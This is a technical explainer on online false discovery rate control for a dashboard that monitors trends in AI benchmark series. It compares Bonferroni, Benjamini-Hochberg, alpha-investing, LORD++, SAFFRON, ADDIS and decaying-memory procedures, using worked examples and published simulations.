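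Wang notes that in general no smaller bound is possible. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the arrangement that reaches this bound when no trend has changed as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". Most analysts who use BY are therefore guarding against a case they will not meet, and *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) finds that such worst-case methods typically have much less power than BH. For negatively related tests, *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a limit on BH's FDR without BY's correction, though it presents this as a first step towards tighter bounds.

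In the example, BY gives no alarms because each of the 40 p-values is above the BY level for its rank. Holm gives two alarms under equally weak assumptions, and it limits the stricter error rate. With 40 series, BY's level first exceeds Bonferroni's at the fifth rank, so BY can raise more alarms than Holm only if it raises at least five. BY will almost never raise five alarms in one update when there are only about 4 breaks a year. An analyst should use BH if they trust the positive dependence assumption, and Holm otherwise.

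### When nothing has changed

If every old trend continues, every alarm is false and the FDR equals the FWER. With independent series, BH at 5% gives at least one false alarm in 5% of such updates, compared with 87% without a correction.

The FWER and FDR differ once some trends have broken. Suppose nine trends have broken and BH detects all of them. The level for a tenth alarm is 0.0125, and the FWER, the chance that at least one of the 31 unchanged series has a p-value below that level, is about 32%. The FDR is still 3.9%, because a false alarm usually comes with nine true ones.

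BH does not limit the average share of alarms that are false when only updates with alarms are counted. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure can, because every alarm is false when nothing has changed. Most updates of a monthly dashboard are like this. With four breaks a year, at least eight of the twelve updates contain no new break, and any new alarm in those months is false.

### Why a monthly correction fails over a year

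Under BH, each monthly update with no breaks has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% over a year and 95% over five years. The average time to the first false alarm is 20 months, the same as for a single series tested every month at the 5% level. BH therefore corrects for monitoring 40 series at once but not for testing them repeatedly.

Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR at the same level in several families of tests also controls it at that level across all of them together, provided the families are large and do not consist only of unchanged cases. A dashboard's monthly families do not meet these conditions, because they are small and most contain no break.

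The effect is large if we keep the earlier assumptions (4 breaks a year, each affecting one test, and an 80% chance of detecting each at the uncorrected 5% level) and also assume that the breaks fall in different months. The last row of the table shows a correction for the whole year.

| Correction | Test level | Chance of a false alarm in a year without breaks | False alarms in a year with 4 breaks | True alarms in a year with 4 breaks |
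|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 23.8 | 3.2 |
| Bonferroni, each month | 0.00125 | 45% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| BH, each month | 0.00125 or higher | 46% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Bonferroni, whole year | 0.000104 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Monthly BH removes 97% of the false alarms and more than half of the true ones. About a third of the alarms over the year are still false, although the FDR in each update is at most 5%. BH does little better than Bonferroni because the extra alarms it raises depend on an update containing several breaks, and updates rarely contain more than one.

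Running BH again on all the p-values collected so far would extend the guarantee to the whole period, but it can reverse earlier alarms, as Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2023) observe in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*. Suppose the five BH alarms in the example are followed by three uneventful months, each with two p-values below 5% and none below 1%. After the first of these updates the analyst has 80 p-values, all the levels are half as high, and only two of the alarms survive. One alarm survives the second update, and none survive the third. The analyst has then withdrawn all five warnings because of uneventful readings, most of them from other series, even though the evidence for those five breaks has not changed.

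### Bonferroni over a fixed horizon

The simplest fix is to apply Bonferroni to all the tests planned for a period. The dashboard runs 40 × 12 = 480 tests a year, so each test uses a level of 0.05 ÷ 480, or about 0.0001. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%. The analyst can judge each p-value as it arrives and never has to withdraw an alarm. The bound also holds if noise carries over from one month to the next, as it does when a lucky record score stays on the chart.

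This protection reduces power, because a reading must lie at least 3.88 standard deviations from its trend to trigger an alarm. A break that an uncorrected test detects 80% of the time is detected only 14% of the time, compared with 34% under monthly Bonferroni. If the dashboard had 4 breaks a year and each affected only one test, it would detect about one every two years. In the example update, even the smallest p-value, 0.0004, raises no alarm.

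Bonferroni also requires the total number of tests in advance, as Ramdas and colleagues emphasise. Planning for five years means 2,400 tests and a level of about 0.00002 for each, which cuts the 14% to 7%. Setting a new 5% budget every January avoids that loss, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years without breaks is then 40%. Under the monthly correction, that chance grows even faster.

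A change of plan within the period is easier to handle. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) describes an adjustment for procedures that divide a budget among a limited number of tests. When the limit changes, the analyst divides the remaining budget among the remaining tests. The same arithmetic works for Bonferroni. Suppose the dashboard adds 10 series at the end of June. The first 240 tests have used half of the 5% budget, and 50 series over six months make 300 more tests, so the new significance level for each test is 0.025 ÷ 300, or about 0.00008.

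A dashboard with no planned end has no total number of tests to divide the error rate by. It needs an online procedure such as alpha-investing or LORD, which sets each test's significance level without knowing how many tests will follow.

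## Alpha-investing and LORD: correcting an endless sequence of tests

The simplest online procedure is *alpha-spending*. The analyst fixes an infinite list of test levels that add up to 5% and uses them in order, so setting the level for the next test requires knowing only how many tests came before. By the union bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however the series are related.

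Robertson and Wason give two examples of such lists. In one, each level is half the previous one, so the 40th test, the last of the first monthly update, has a level of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the other, the level falls more slowly and equals 0.0304 ÷ t² for test number t. That gives 0.03 at test 1, 0.0003 at test 10, 0.000019 at test 40 and 0.00000013 at test 480, the last of the first year. At test 480, a reading has to lie 5.3 standard deviations from its trend to raise an alarm, and a break that an uncorrected test catches 80% of the time is caught less than 1% of the time.

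A different list only changes how soon this happens, because an endless list of positive numbers with a finite sum must shrink towards zero.

### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008) introduced a way to refill the error budget. The method works because the false discovery rate is a proportion. If 5% of alarms may be false, 100 alarms allow five false ones on average, while 10 alarms allow only half of one. Each new alarm therefore justifies a slightly larger error budget for later tests.

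The analyst keeps a running balance, the *alpha-wealth*. For a 5% target, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 0.05.
2. Choose a level for the next test. Its price is level ÷ (1 − level), which must not exceed the current wealth.
3. If the test raises no alarm, subtract the price.
4. If it raises an alarm, pay nothing and add a reward of 0.05.

If the first test has a level of 1% and raises no alarm, the wealth falls by 0.0101, from 0.05 to 0.0399. If it raises an alarm, the wealth rises to 0.10.

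The price looks odd, but it makes the accounts balance. A series that is still on its old trend raises an alarm with probability equal to the level, and otherwise pays the price. The average payment is (1 − level) × level ÷ (1 − level), which is just the level, and that is also the expected number of false alarms from the test. As a result, the following inequality holds on average at every point in the sequence:

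false alarms so far + wealth left ≤ 0.05 × (alarms so far + 1)

At the start, both sides equal 0.05. A test on an unchanged series does not change the average difference between them, because the payments offset the false alarms. A test on a broken series adds 0.05 to both sides if it raises an alarm, and lowers the left side if it doesn't. The left side therefore never exceeds the right on average. Since the wealth is never negative, the average number of false alarms is at most 0.05 × (average number of alarms + 1).

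This ratio, average false alarms ÷ (average alarms + 1), is the *marginal false discovery rate* (mFDR), a modified form of the FDR. The extra 1 is needed when nothing ever changes. Every alarm is then false, so without the extra 1 the ratio would be 100% whenever a false alarm was possible. With it, the 5% limit means that an unchanged dashboard produces at most 0.053 false alarms on average over its lifetime.

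The mFDR divides one average by another, so it can differ widely from the FDR, which is the average of a proportion. A dashboard might raise one false alarm in half of all years and 19 true alarms in the other half. On average, 0.5 of its 10 alarms a year are false, so the mFDR is just under 5%. But every alarm is false in half of the years and none is false in the rest, so the FDR is 50%. Foster and Stine acknowledge that the mFDR is the weaker criterion, and partly make up for this by proving that the limit also holds at the moment of each alarm. According to Robertson and colleagues, the two rates are almost the same in some published simulations and differ in others.

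Alpha-investing doesn't specify the level for each test. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) describes a rule from Foster and Stine that divides the current wealth by one plus the number of tests since the last alarm, counting the current one. With an initial wealth of 0.05 and no alarms, the levels are 0.025 at test 1, 0.00044 at test 10 and 0.00003 at test 40. Right after an alarm, the next test's level is half the current wealth. This works well when real effects come in clusters, as they might on a dashboard when one model release changes several benchmark scores.

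The deduction for a test that raises no alarm causes trouble when the test level is high. At a level of 50%, it reduces the wealth by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, as much as twenty rewards add. In Javanmard and Montanari's simulations of 3,000 tests, alpha-investing lost power when real effects were very common, because a long run of alarms pushed the levels so high that the procedure could effectively stop.

### A general rule for prices and rewards

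Aharoni and Rosset extended the idea in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) by separating the price of a test from its level. In the notation of later papers, the analyst always pays the price and receives the reward only after an alarm:

new wealth = old wealth − price + reward (if there is an alarm)

The price may not exceed the old wealth, and the reward has two limits:

- reward ≤ price + b
- reward ≤ price ÷ level + b − 1

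The constant b is the largest net gain that an alarm can bring, and the first limit enforces this directly. The second limit keeps the deduction for each test large enough that a test on an unchanged series reduces the wealth by at least (1 − b) × level on average. The wealth therefore still shrinks in line with the false alarms that the analyst should expect.

The two limits are equal when a test deducts level ÷ (1 − level) from the alpha-wealth, as in alpha-investing. The table shows how other deductions affect a test at the 1% level when b is 0.05.

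| Price | Largest reward | Net gain from an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 0.0700 | 0.0500 |
| 0.0101 | 0.0601 | 0.0500 |
| 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 |
| 0.0098 | 0.0300 | 0.0202 |
| 0.0095 | 0 | −0.0095 |

Deducting more than 0.0101 of alpha-wealth for the test is wasteful, because it loses more wealth when there is no alarm and doesn't increase the gain when there is one. Deducting 1% less reduces the gain from an alarm by a fifth. An analyst who expects few alarms might still accept that reduction, because the smaller deduction applies to every test.

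Aharoni and Rosset proved that these rules control the mFDR. Javanmard and Montanari then proved that they control the FDR itself under three conditions. The p-values of unchanged series must be independent of each other and of all the other p-values, the starting wealth plus b must be at most 5%, and the rule must be *monotone*, meaning that an additional past alarm never lowers a later test level. Foster and Stine's way of setting levels is not monotone. An extra alarm restarts the count of tests, so the analyst spends a large balance quickly and may have less left for much later tests. In *SAFFRON* (2018), Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues give this as the reason that the original alpha-investing is proven to control only the mFDR, and they derive a monotone version that controls the FDR.

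### LOND and LORD

*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) introduced the first procedures with a proof of online FDR control. One of them, LOND ("levels based on number of discoveries"), takes a list of alpha-spending levels and multiplies each one by the number of alarms so far plus one. After three alarms, each test has four times the level it would have under alpha-spending. But the levels in the list keep shrinking, so the multiplier has to keep growing to hold the test levels steady. According to the guide to *onlineFDR*, a Bioconductor package that implements most of these procedures, LOND's levels go to zero very quickly unless alarms arrive continually from the start.

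LORD, "levels based on recent discovery", solves this problem by restarting its sequence of test levels after each alarm. In the 2015 version, the first test after an alarm has the same level as the very first test, whether the alarm came at test 10 or test 10,000. The 2017 paper describes three versions. One uses only the time of the latest alarm, another uses the wealth held at that time, and in the third, LORD 2, every past alarm adds its own contribution to the levels of the tests that follow it. LORD 2 is monotone, so the FDR guarantee applies.

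The guarantee required the starting wealth and the reward for each alarm to share the 5%. An analyst who started with 0.025 could earn only 0.025 per alarm, half of what the weaker mFDR guarantee allowed. Ramdas and colleagues showed that only the first alarm needs this restriction, and they removed it for later alarms in an improved procedure called LORD++. Statisticians calculate the share of alarms that are false by dividing by the number of alarms, or by 1 if there are none. The first alarm therefore leaves the divisor at 1 and makes no room for more false alarms. Each later alarm increases the divisor, so it can earn the full 0.05.

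### LORD++ step by step

LORD++ needs a target α, a starting wealth W₀, and a list of weights γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on that never increase and add up to at most 1. If the first alarm came at test τ₁, the second at test τ₂ and so on, then the level for test t is

W₀ × γ(t) + (α − W₀) × γ(t − τ₁) + α × [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

The formula includes only alarms raised before test t. The first term spreads the starting wealth over the whole sequence of tests. The second spreads the reward for the first alarm over the tests after it, and each term in the brackets does the same for a later alarm.

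Ramdas and colleagues suggest a starting wealth of α ÷ 2 and the weights

γ(j) = 0.0722 × ln(max(j, 2)) ÷ (j × e^√(ln j))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Javanmard and Montanari arrived at this shape by looking for weights that give high power on normally distributed data. They put the constant at 0.0772, the value that makes the weights add up to exactly 1. With 0.0722 the sum is about 0.94, so the guarantee still holds, and the levels are about 6% lower than they need to be.

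For a 5% target, the starting wealth is 0.025. The first test's level is 0.025 × 0.0500 = 0.00125. By test 10, the weight has fallen to 0.0036 and the level to 0.00009. The table compares a run of tests without alarms to one with alarms at tests 10 and 20. The last column shows the chance, in the second run, of catching a break that an uncorrected 5% test catches 80% of the time.

| Test | Level, no alarms | Level, alarms at 10 and 20 | Chance of catching a break |
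|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.000091 | 0.000091 | 13% |
| 11 | 0.000084 | 0.0013 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.000077 | 0.00035 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.000048 | 0.00014 | 16% |
| 21 | 0.000046 | 0.0026 | 42% |
| 22 | 0.000044 | 0.00067 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.000024 | 0.00015 | 16% |

LORD++ runs its first test at the same level as every test under a monthly Bonferroni correction for 40 series. If there has been no alarm, it is stricter from the ninth test onwards than a Bonferroni correction for the whole year, which uses a level of 0.000104 per test. Most of each reward's effect is gone after one test. The level is 0.0013 right after the first alarm, but one test later it is only about a quarter of that.

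Levels fall this fast because the weights must cover an endless sequence of tests. In the run without alarms, the first 40 tests use only 0.0040 of the starting 0.025, leaving 84% unused. If the number of tests has a known upper limit, the analyst can set the weights beyond it to zero and divide the budget among the tests up to that limit. Robertson and colleagues report that these bounded versions always have more power, with substantial gains when there are fewer than 100 tests.

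The dashboard tests 40 series on the same day, so their order within an update is arbitrary, but it determines their test levels. In the first update, the first series is tested at a level about 50 times as high as the fortieth, and an alarm raises the level most for whichever series comes next. The *onlineFDR* package shuffles tests that share a date, and its guide recommends a deliberate order only if the analyst knows in advance which series are more likely to give small p-values. With the method of Ramdas and colleagues, the analyst can also give such series a higher weight, which raises their test levels but reduces the reward for an alarm. Batch versions of these procedures avoid the ordering problem by testing a whole update together.

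### Why the false share stays below 5%

Ramdas and colleagues justify LORD++ with an estimate much like the one behind Benjamini–Hochberg. After any number of tests, the analyst can calculate

estimated false share = sum of all test levels so far ÷ number of alarms so far

with 1 in place of the number of alarms if there have been none. The sum of the levels is at least the number of false alarms to expect, and usually more, because it also includes the levels of tests on broken series, which cannot produce false alarms.

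LORD++ keeps this estimate at or below 5% at all times. Before the first alarm, the test levels add up to at most 0.025. The first alarm raises this limit to 0.05 and each later alarm adds another 0.05, so from then on the total is at most 0.05 times the number of alarms. In the run with alarms at tests 10 and 20, the levels up to test 30 add up to 0.0124, and dividing by two alarms gives an estimate of 0.6%. The limit by then is 0.10, and the unused part is wealth kept for later tests.

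An estimate below 5% does not by itself prove that the FDR is below 5%, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how the p-values are related.

- If each unchanged series, given all past decisions, still has at most its test level as the chance of a false alarm, then the mFDR is at most 5%.
- If the p-values of unchanged series are also independent of each other and of all the other p-values, then the FDR is at most 5%. The levels must be monotone, as they are in LORD++.

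Both conditions are doubtful for AI indicators, which share releases and test questions and carry lucky records over from one update to the next.

The FDR guarantee applies at any date fixed in advance. Robertson and colleagues note that if the date depends on the results, LORD++ controls only the mFDR. A body would be choosing the date this way if it counted up its false alarms right after a surprising alarm.

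If nothing ever changes, the LORD++ test levels before a first false alarm add up to at most the starting wealth of 0.025, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 2.5%. Under monthly Benjamini–Hochberg, the chance of having at least one within five years is 95%. LORD++ achieves this by lowering the test levels, which become extremely small after a long period without alarms.

### A run on fifteen p-values

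The *onlineFDR* guide applies LOND to 15 invented p-values, seven of which are below 5%. The table adds the alpha-spending levels from the same list and the LORD++ levels from the formula above. Bold marks an alarm.

| Test | p-value | Alpha-spending | LOND | LORD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000000000003 | **0.00268** | **0.00268** | **0.00125** |
| 2 | 0.00143 | 0.00058 | 0.00116 | **0.00152** |
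| 4 | 0.00174 | 0.00041 | 0.00082 | 0.00097 |
| 5 | 0.00171 | 0.00035 | 0.00070 | 0.00082 |
| 7 | 0.000036 | **0.00027** | **0.00053** | **0.00059** |
| 9 | 0.000000076 | **0.00021** | **0.00064** | **0.00100** |
| 15 | 0.000487 | 0.00013 | **0.00054** | **0.00078** |
| **Alarms** | | **3** | **4** | **5** |

LORD++ has the lowest level at the first test because it sets half of the 5% aside for the first reward, but it has the highest level at every later test in the table. The p-value of 0.00143 raises an alarm only because it comes right after the first alarm. If it had come fourth and the p-value of 0.00174 had come second, neither would have raised an alarm.

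Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all 15 p-values together, raises seven alarms.

### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ deducts from the error budget for every test as if the old trend held. SAFFRON, introduced in the 2018 paper of that name, deducts less for tests where the trend has probably broken. The analyst picks a cutoff, usually 0.5, and calls any p-value at or below it a *candidate*. Tests with candidate p-values use none of the budget. At a cutoff of 0.5, every other test uses level ÷ (1 − 0.5), or twice its level.

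For an unchanged series, the p-value is above 0.5 half of the time, so a test uses the same amount of the error budget on average as in LORD++. For a broken series, a p-value above 0.5 is rare. If an uncorrected test catches the break 80% of the time, the p-value is above 0.5 in less than 2% of tests, and a test uses about 3% of its level on average. SAFFRON's saving is therefore roughly the share of tests that face a real break. Alpha-investing is a special case of SAFFRON in which the cutoff equals the test level, so a test uses none of the budget only if it raises an alarm.

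SAFFRON builds this saving into its formula, which looks like the one for LORD++ but moves to the next weight in the list only after a test that is not a candidate. The starting wealth and the rewards are half as large to make up for the candidates, which use up no wealth. The usual weights are proportional to j^−1.6, which puts more of the budget into early tests. With a starting wealth of 0.0125, SAFFRON's significance level is about 0.0055 at test 1 and typically about 0.00004 at test 40 if there are no alarms.

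ADDIS, which Tian and Ramdas proposed in 2019, also uses less of the error allowance on unchanged series whose p-values tend to be too large. Suppose an analyst tests only for acceleration, and a series is running half a standard deviation below its trend. Its p-value is above 0.5 about 69% of the time, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm than the calculation assumes. ADDIS discards every p-value above 0.5 as though the test had never taken place and doubles the rest to allow for the selection. For unchanged series with exact p-values, half of the tests drop out, which only offsets the doubling. In the example, 69% drop out, which more than offsets it.

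The dashboard's two-sided tests with known noise produce exact p-values, so ADDIS has no advantage there. It might help on a real dashboard that uses one-sided tests or deliberately conservative p-values, such as those that stay valid however often the analyst looks at the data. SAFFRON and ADDIS need the same independence as LORD++ for their FDR guarantees, and ADDIS also needs a condition on the shape of the p-value distribution for unchanged series.

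### How the procedures compare

Robertson and colleagues compared the procedures in a simulation with 1,000 one-sided tests per run, a 5% target and 10,000 runs per setting. Each test used one normally distributed reading with a standard deviation of 1. The mean was 3 for tests with a real effect and −0.5 for the rest. The negative mean makes the p-values of those tests too large, which favours ADDIS. They varied the share of tests with a real effect from 1% to 90%, and measured power as the average share of real effects that a procedure found.

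| Procedure | Power in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Below 20% at every share of real effects |
| LORD++ | Well above alpha-spending unless real effects are very rare; well below Benjamini–Hochberg throughout |
| SAFFRON | Above LORD++ when more than 5% of tests have a real effect, and above Benjamini–Hochberg when more than 50% do |
| ADDIS | Above SAFFRON except when nearly all effects are real, and above Benjamini–Hochberg when more than 20% are |
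| Monotone alpha-investing | Very similar to SAFFRON |

Every procedure in the table kept the FDR below 5%. Without a correction, the FDR was above 5% whenever fewer than 30% of tests had a real effect, and it reached 65% when only 1% did.

SAFFRON even had more power than uncorrected testing when more than 70% of effects were real, and ADDIS did when more than 60% were. This is possible because a 5% limit on the share of alarms that are false allows test levels far above 5% when almost all alarms are true. If 900 of 1,000 tests have real effects and the procedure finds them all, about 47 of the other 100 tests can raise false alarms.

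In the running dashboard, breaks affect 0.8% of tests, slightly below the lowest share in the simulation. At that lowest share, LORD++ gains little over alpha-spending, and SAFFRON does not beat LORD++. Robertson and colleagues suggest that methods like SAFFRON, which adjust to the share of real effects, help when that share is around 10% or 20%.

The number of tests matters as well. The same review applies the procedures to 172,328 p-values from an international project that switches off mouse genes one at a time and records the effects. In the tests for an effect of the missing gene, the online procedures found two to three times as many effects as testing at the project's fixed level of 0.0001. ADDIS found almost 50% more than LORD++, and SAFFRON almost 70% more.

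The results were very different for STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that compared seven treatments with standard care. The researchers assumed at most 20 treatments and used bounded versions of the procedures. Uncorrected testing found three effective treatments, SAFFRON and Benjamini–Hochberg found two, and ADDIS and plain Bonferroni found one. LORD++ found none. Robertson and colleagues conclude that online procedures are most powerful with more than 1,000 tests, a number the dashboard would reach after 25 months.

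## What happens to online procedures when real breaks are rare

LORD++ gains new error budget only when it raises an alarm, and only 4 of the running dashboard's 480 tests a year involve a real break. The table shows how the test level changes during a period without alarms. The last column again gives the chance of catching a break that an uncorrected 5% test catches 80% of the time.

| Time without an alarm | Test level | Deviation needed | Chance of catching a break |
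|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (40 tests) | 0.000024 | 4.2 standard deviations | 8% |
| 1 year (480 tests) | 0.0000019 | 4.8 | 2.5% |
| 5 years (2,400 tests) | 0.00000036 | 5.1 | 1% |

After a quiet year, the LORD++ test level is about one-fiftieth of the 0.000104 that a Bonferroni correction planned for the same 480 tests would use. Over that first year, LORD++ detects about 0.2 of the four breaks on average, compared with 0.6 for Bonferroni.

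This state is called *alpha-death*. Ramdas and colleagues consider it reasonable when an analyst already has all the p-values and only chooses the order in which to test them, because the error budget for that set has run out. They think it may be unacceptable to a company that tests new things every week, because the company might never make another useful discovery.

On the dashboard, alpha-death sets in long before the starting wealth is used up. The first 480 tests use only about a quarter of it. An alarm raises the test level, but one update later the level is back to about 0.00003.

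Switching to SAFFRON or ADDIS does not solve the problem. Rebjock and colleagues found that when real effects are rare, both perform as poorly as LORD. If a break's deviation keeps growing, it will eventually cross even a very strict threshold, but only after months.

### Piggybacking

The opposite problem appears after a run of true alarms. Each one adds to the alpha-wealth, so the procedure can test later series at much more lenient levels. Ramdas and colleagues call this *piggybacking*. Robertson and colleagues explain that it can cause a local spike in the false discovery rate even though the rate over the whole record stays within its limit.

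In a fast-moving year for AI, a new generation of models could push 20 of the 40 series so far off their old trends that every monthly test on them raises an alarm. If the analysts keep the old trends until they have enough data to fit new ones, LORD++ receives rewards for 240 true alarms. By the end of the year, its test level is about 0.006, which is higher than under a monthly Bonferroni correction.

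Now suppose the analysts fit new trends in January and nothing changes for a year. The expected number of false alarms in that year is about 0.6, roughly 100 times as many as on a dashboard with no past alarms. Any alarm in this second year is false, yet false alarms make up less than 1% of all alarms over the two years.

Much of this comes from counting the same break every month. If the analysts had fitted a new trend after each alarm, the 20 breaks would have produced 20 rewards, all in the first month, instead of 240 over the year. The expected number of false alarms in the quiet year would then have been about 0.03.

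Ramdas and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 2,000 tests, in which most of the first 1,000 had real effects and most of the rest did not. Soon after the change, the share of recent alarms that were false rose sharply under LORD++.

### Forgetting old alarms

Alpha-death and piggybacking have a common cause, which is that the procedure never forgets. It weighs an alarm from five years ago the same as one from last week. Ramdas and colleagues therefore proposed the *decaying-memory false discovery rate* (mem-FDR), which gives old alarms less weight. The analyst picks a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and an alarm raised k tests ago counts as δ^k of an alarm:

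- decayed false alarms = sum of δ^k over all false alarms so far
- decayed alarms = sum of δ^k over all alarms so far
- mem-FDR = average of (decayed false alarms ÷ decayed alarms), dividing by 1 if the decayed alarms add up to less than 1

With δ = 1, this is the ordinary FDR. A smaller δ can give a very different result. Suppose a dashboard raised nine true alarms a year ago and one false alarm today. The ordinary false share is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. With δ = 0.99, the nine old alarms together count as only 0.07 of an alarm, so the decayed false share is 1 ÷ 1.07, or 93%.

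The discount δ applies per test, so the number of months it covers depends on the number of series on the dashboard. The *effective memory*, the total weight of an endless run of past tests, is 1 ÷ (1 − δ) tests.

| | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an alarm from a year ago | 0.8% | 62% |
| Time until an alarm has half its weight | 1.7 months | 17 months |
| Effective memory | 100 tests, or 2.5 months | 1,000 tests, or 25 months |

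Setting δ = 0.99, as both Ramdas and colleagues and Rebjock and colleagues did in their simulations, would make the dashboard forget most of its alarms within a quarter. An effective memory of one year would require δ = 0.998.

Mem-LORD++, the decayed version of LORD++, multiplies each past reward by the same discount. In the 2,000-test simulation, it largely smoothed out the spike, though it had less power than LORD++ in the second half.

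But the discount makes alpha-death worse. One year after its last alarm, mem-LORD++ with δ = 0.99 tests at a level of about 0.00000002, roughly 100 times stricter than LORD++ in the same position. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the analyst *abstain* from testing when the wealth is too low. The weight of past alarms continues to shrink in the meantime, and once the decayed number of alarms falls below a chosen tolerance, the procedure restarts with its original wealth.

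They tested this on a stream in which 1% of tests had a real effect, close to the dashboard's 0.8%. The procedure paused when its wealth fell below 5% of the starting amount and restarted when the decayed number of alarms fell below 0.1. Without the pauses, mem-LORD++ ran out of wealth and made no more discoveries, while the version with pauses recovered and made new ones.

The pauses would be long on a monthly dashboard. With δ = 0.99, the weight of a single alarm takes 229 tests, or almost six months, to decay to 0.1. With δ = 0.999, it takes almost five years. Rebjock and colleagues object that no alarm is possible during a pause, however extreme the reading, and that FDR control after the restart has not been proven.

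Ramdas and colleagues also mention restarting on a fixed schedule, such as every calendar year. This avoids the pauses, but LORD++ restarted each January would still catch only about 4% of the dashboard's breaks.

### A floor under the test level

Rebjock and colleagues noticed that forgetting makes pauses unnecessary. If old tests lose weight, their costs do too. Testing forever at a constant level c has a discounted total cost of at most

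c × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = c ÷ (1 − δ)

If c is the starting wealth times (1 − δ), this total never exceeds the starting wealth. The procedure can therefore keep a permanent minimum test level, however long ago the last alarm was. In the notation used for LORD++, the level for test t is

W₀ × max(γ(t), 1 − δ) + (α − W₀) × [δ^(t − τ₁) × γ(t − τ₁) + δ^(t − τ₂) × γ(t − τ₂) + …]

The first term never falls below W₀ × (1 − δ). The second term adds a temporary boost after each alarm, and this boost fades faster than in LORD++. If the p-values are independent, the mem-FDR stays at or below α at every date fixed in advance.

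With a starting wealth of 0.025 and δ = 0.99, the floor is 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025. This equals the per-test threshold of a Bonferroni correction that spreads a 2.5% error budget over 100 tests, the length of the effective memory. The table compares the floor at two discount factors with LORD++ and a Bonferroni correction that gets a new 5% budget each year.

| Procedure | Test level after a quiet year | Chance of catching a break | Expected false alarms in ten years without breaks |
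|---|---|---|---|
| LORD++ | 0.0000019 | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| Floor, δ = 0.999 | 0.000025 | 8% | 0.12 |
| Bonferroni, whole year | 0.000104 | 14% | 0.5 |
| Floor, δ = 0.99 | 0.00025 | 20% | 1.2 |

Choosing the discount factor in effect sets a fixed test level, and the boosts after alarms add little on a dashboard with so few breaks.

### The experiments

Rebjock and colleagues tested their decayed versions of LORD and SAFFRON on artificial data. They generated 100 datasets of 20,000 points at each of a range of anomaly rates from 0.01% to 90%. Ordinary points came from a standard normal distribution and anomalies from a wider one with the same mean, so many anomalies looked like ordinary points. The target FDR was 10% and δ was 0.99.

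| Procedure | Power as anomalies became rarer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LORD, SAFFRON, ADDIS | Fell quickly to zero | Ordinary FDR low, because there were almost no alarms |
| Decayed LORD, decayed SAFFRON | Stayed well above zero | Decayed FDR under control, but ordinary FDR rose |

The ordinary FDR rises because false alarms outnumber the few real anomalies. At the lowest anomaly rate, a dataset has only two anomalies on average. If the starting wealth is half the 10% target, the floor for decayed LORD is 0.0005, which produces about 10 false alarms in 20,000 points. Even if the procedure catches both anomalies, more than 80% of the alarms are false.

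They also used a public dataset of server measurements, in which 4.16% of the time points are anomalous. Neither the standard nor the decayed procedures kept the ordinary FDR very close to the target, but both kept the decayed FDR much closer. The decayed procedures had higher power when the target was strict, and also when the procedures were compared at the same actual FDR.

In this test, Rebjock and colleagues took the smallest p-value across all the measurements on a server at each time point, without correcting for the number of measurements. This makes the p-values too small, as when an analyst reports only the most extreme of 40 series. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the procedures would control errors with valid p-values.

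In a further comparison, the decayed versions of the procedures gave about the same trade-off between power and false alarms as a fixed test level. Their advantage is that the analyst can set a target for the decayed FDR in advance, without labelled examples of past anomalies. Rebjock and colleagues did not study how to choose δ, though they expect the choice to have a noticeable effect on performance.

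### What the guarantee leaves out

The mem-FDR limit covers only recent alarms, so false alarms keep accumulating over the years. With δ = 0.99 and no breaks, the dashboard has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Under LORD++, that chance never exceeds 2.5%.

The false share of the whole record can also exceed 5%. With 4 breaks a year, the floor at δ = 0.99 gives about 0.8 true alarms and 0.12 false ones a year, so about 13% of all alarms are false. The mem-FDR is still below 5% because on most dates the memory holds no recent alarm, and the false share then counts as zero or close to it. Critics will probably judge a body that publishes its alarms by the 13%, since they can count every warning it has issued.

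*A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that some accumulation of false alarms is unavoidable. A procedure that always keeps some minimum chance of catching a break must keep its test level above a fixed value, so its false alarms grow in proportion to the number of tests. On the dashboard, for example, keeping a 50% chance requires a test level of at least 0.0051, which means about 2.4 false alarms a year.

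However, they also prove that procedures such as LOND, LORD and SAFFRON, whose levels add up to a limited total when there are no alarms, can miss a number of real effects that grows in proportion to the length of the run. This happens when the first half of a long run has no real effects and every test in the second half has one.

This proof assumes weak effects, for which the chance of detection is at most a fixed multiple of the test level. The breaks in the running example are stronger. At a level of 0.0000019, the 2.5% chance of detection is about 13,000 times the level, and this ratio rises as the level falls. If every test suddenly had such a break to detect, LORD++ would raise an alarm after about 40 tests on average and begin to recover, but four scattered breaks a year are too few for that.

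### Newer procedures

Several recent papers build on the decaying-memory FDR. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) uses it as the design target for a system that looks for anomalies in sensor data. *SCORE* (2026), which returns part of the error budget when the evidence for an alarm is stronger than necessary, includes versions with decaying memory. Proving that its most powerful variants control the error rate requires a further condition on how the tests depend on each other.

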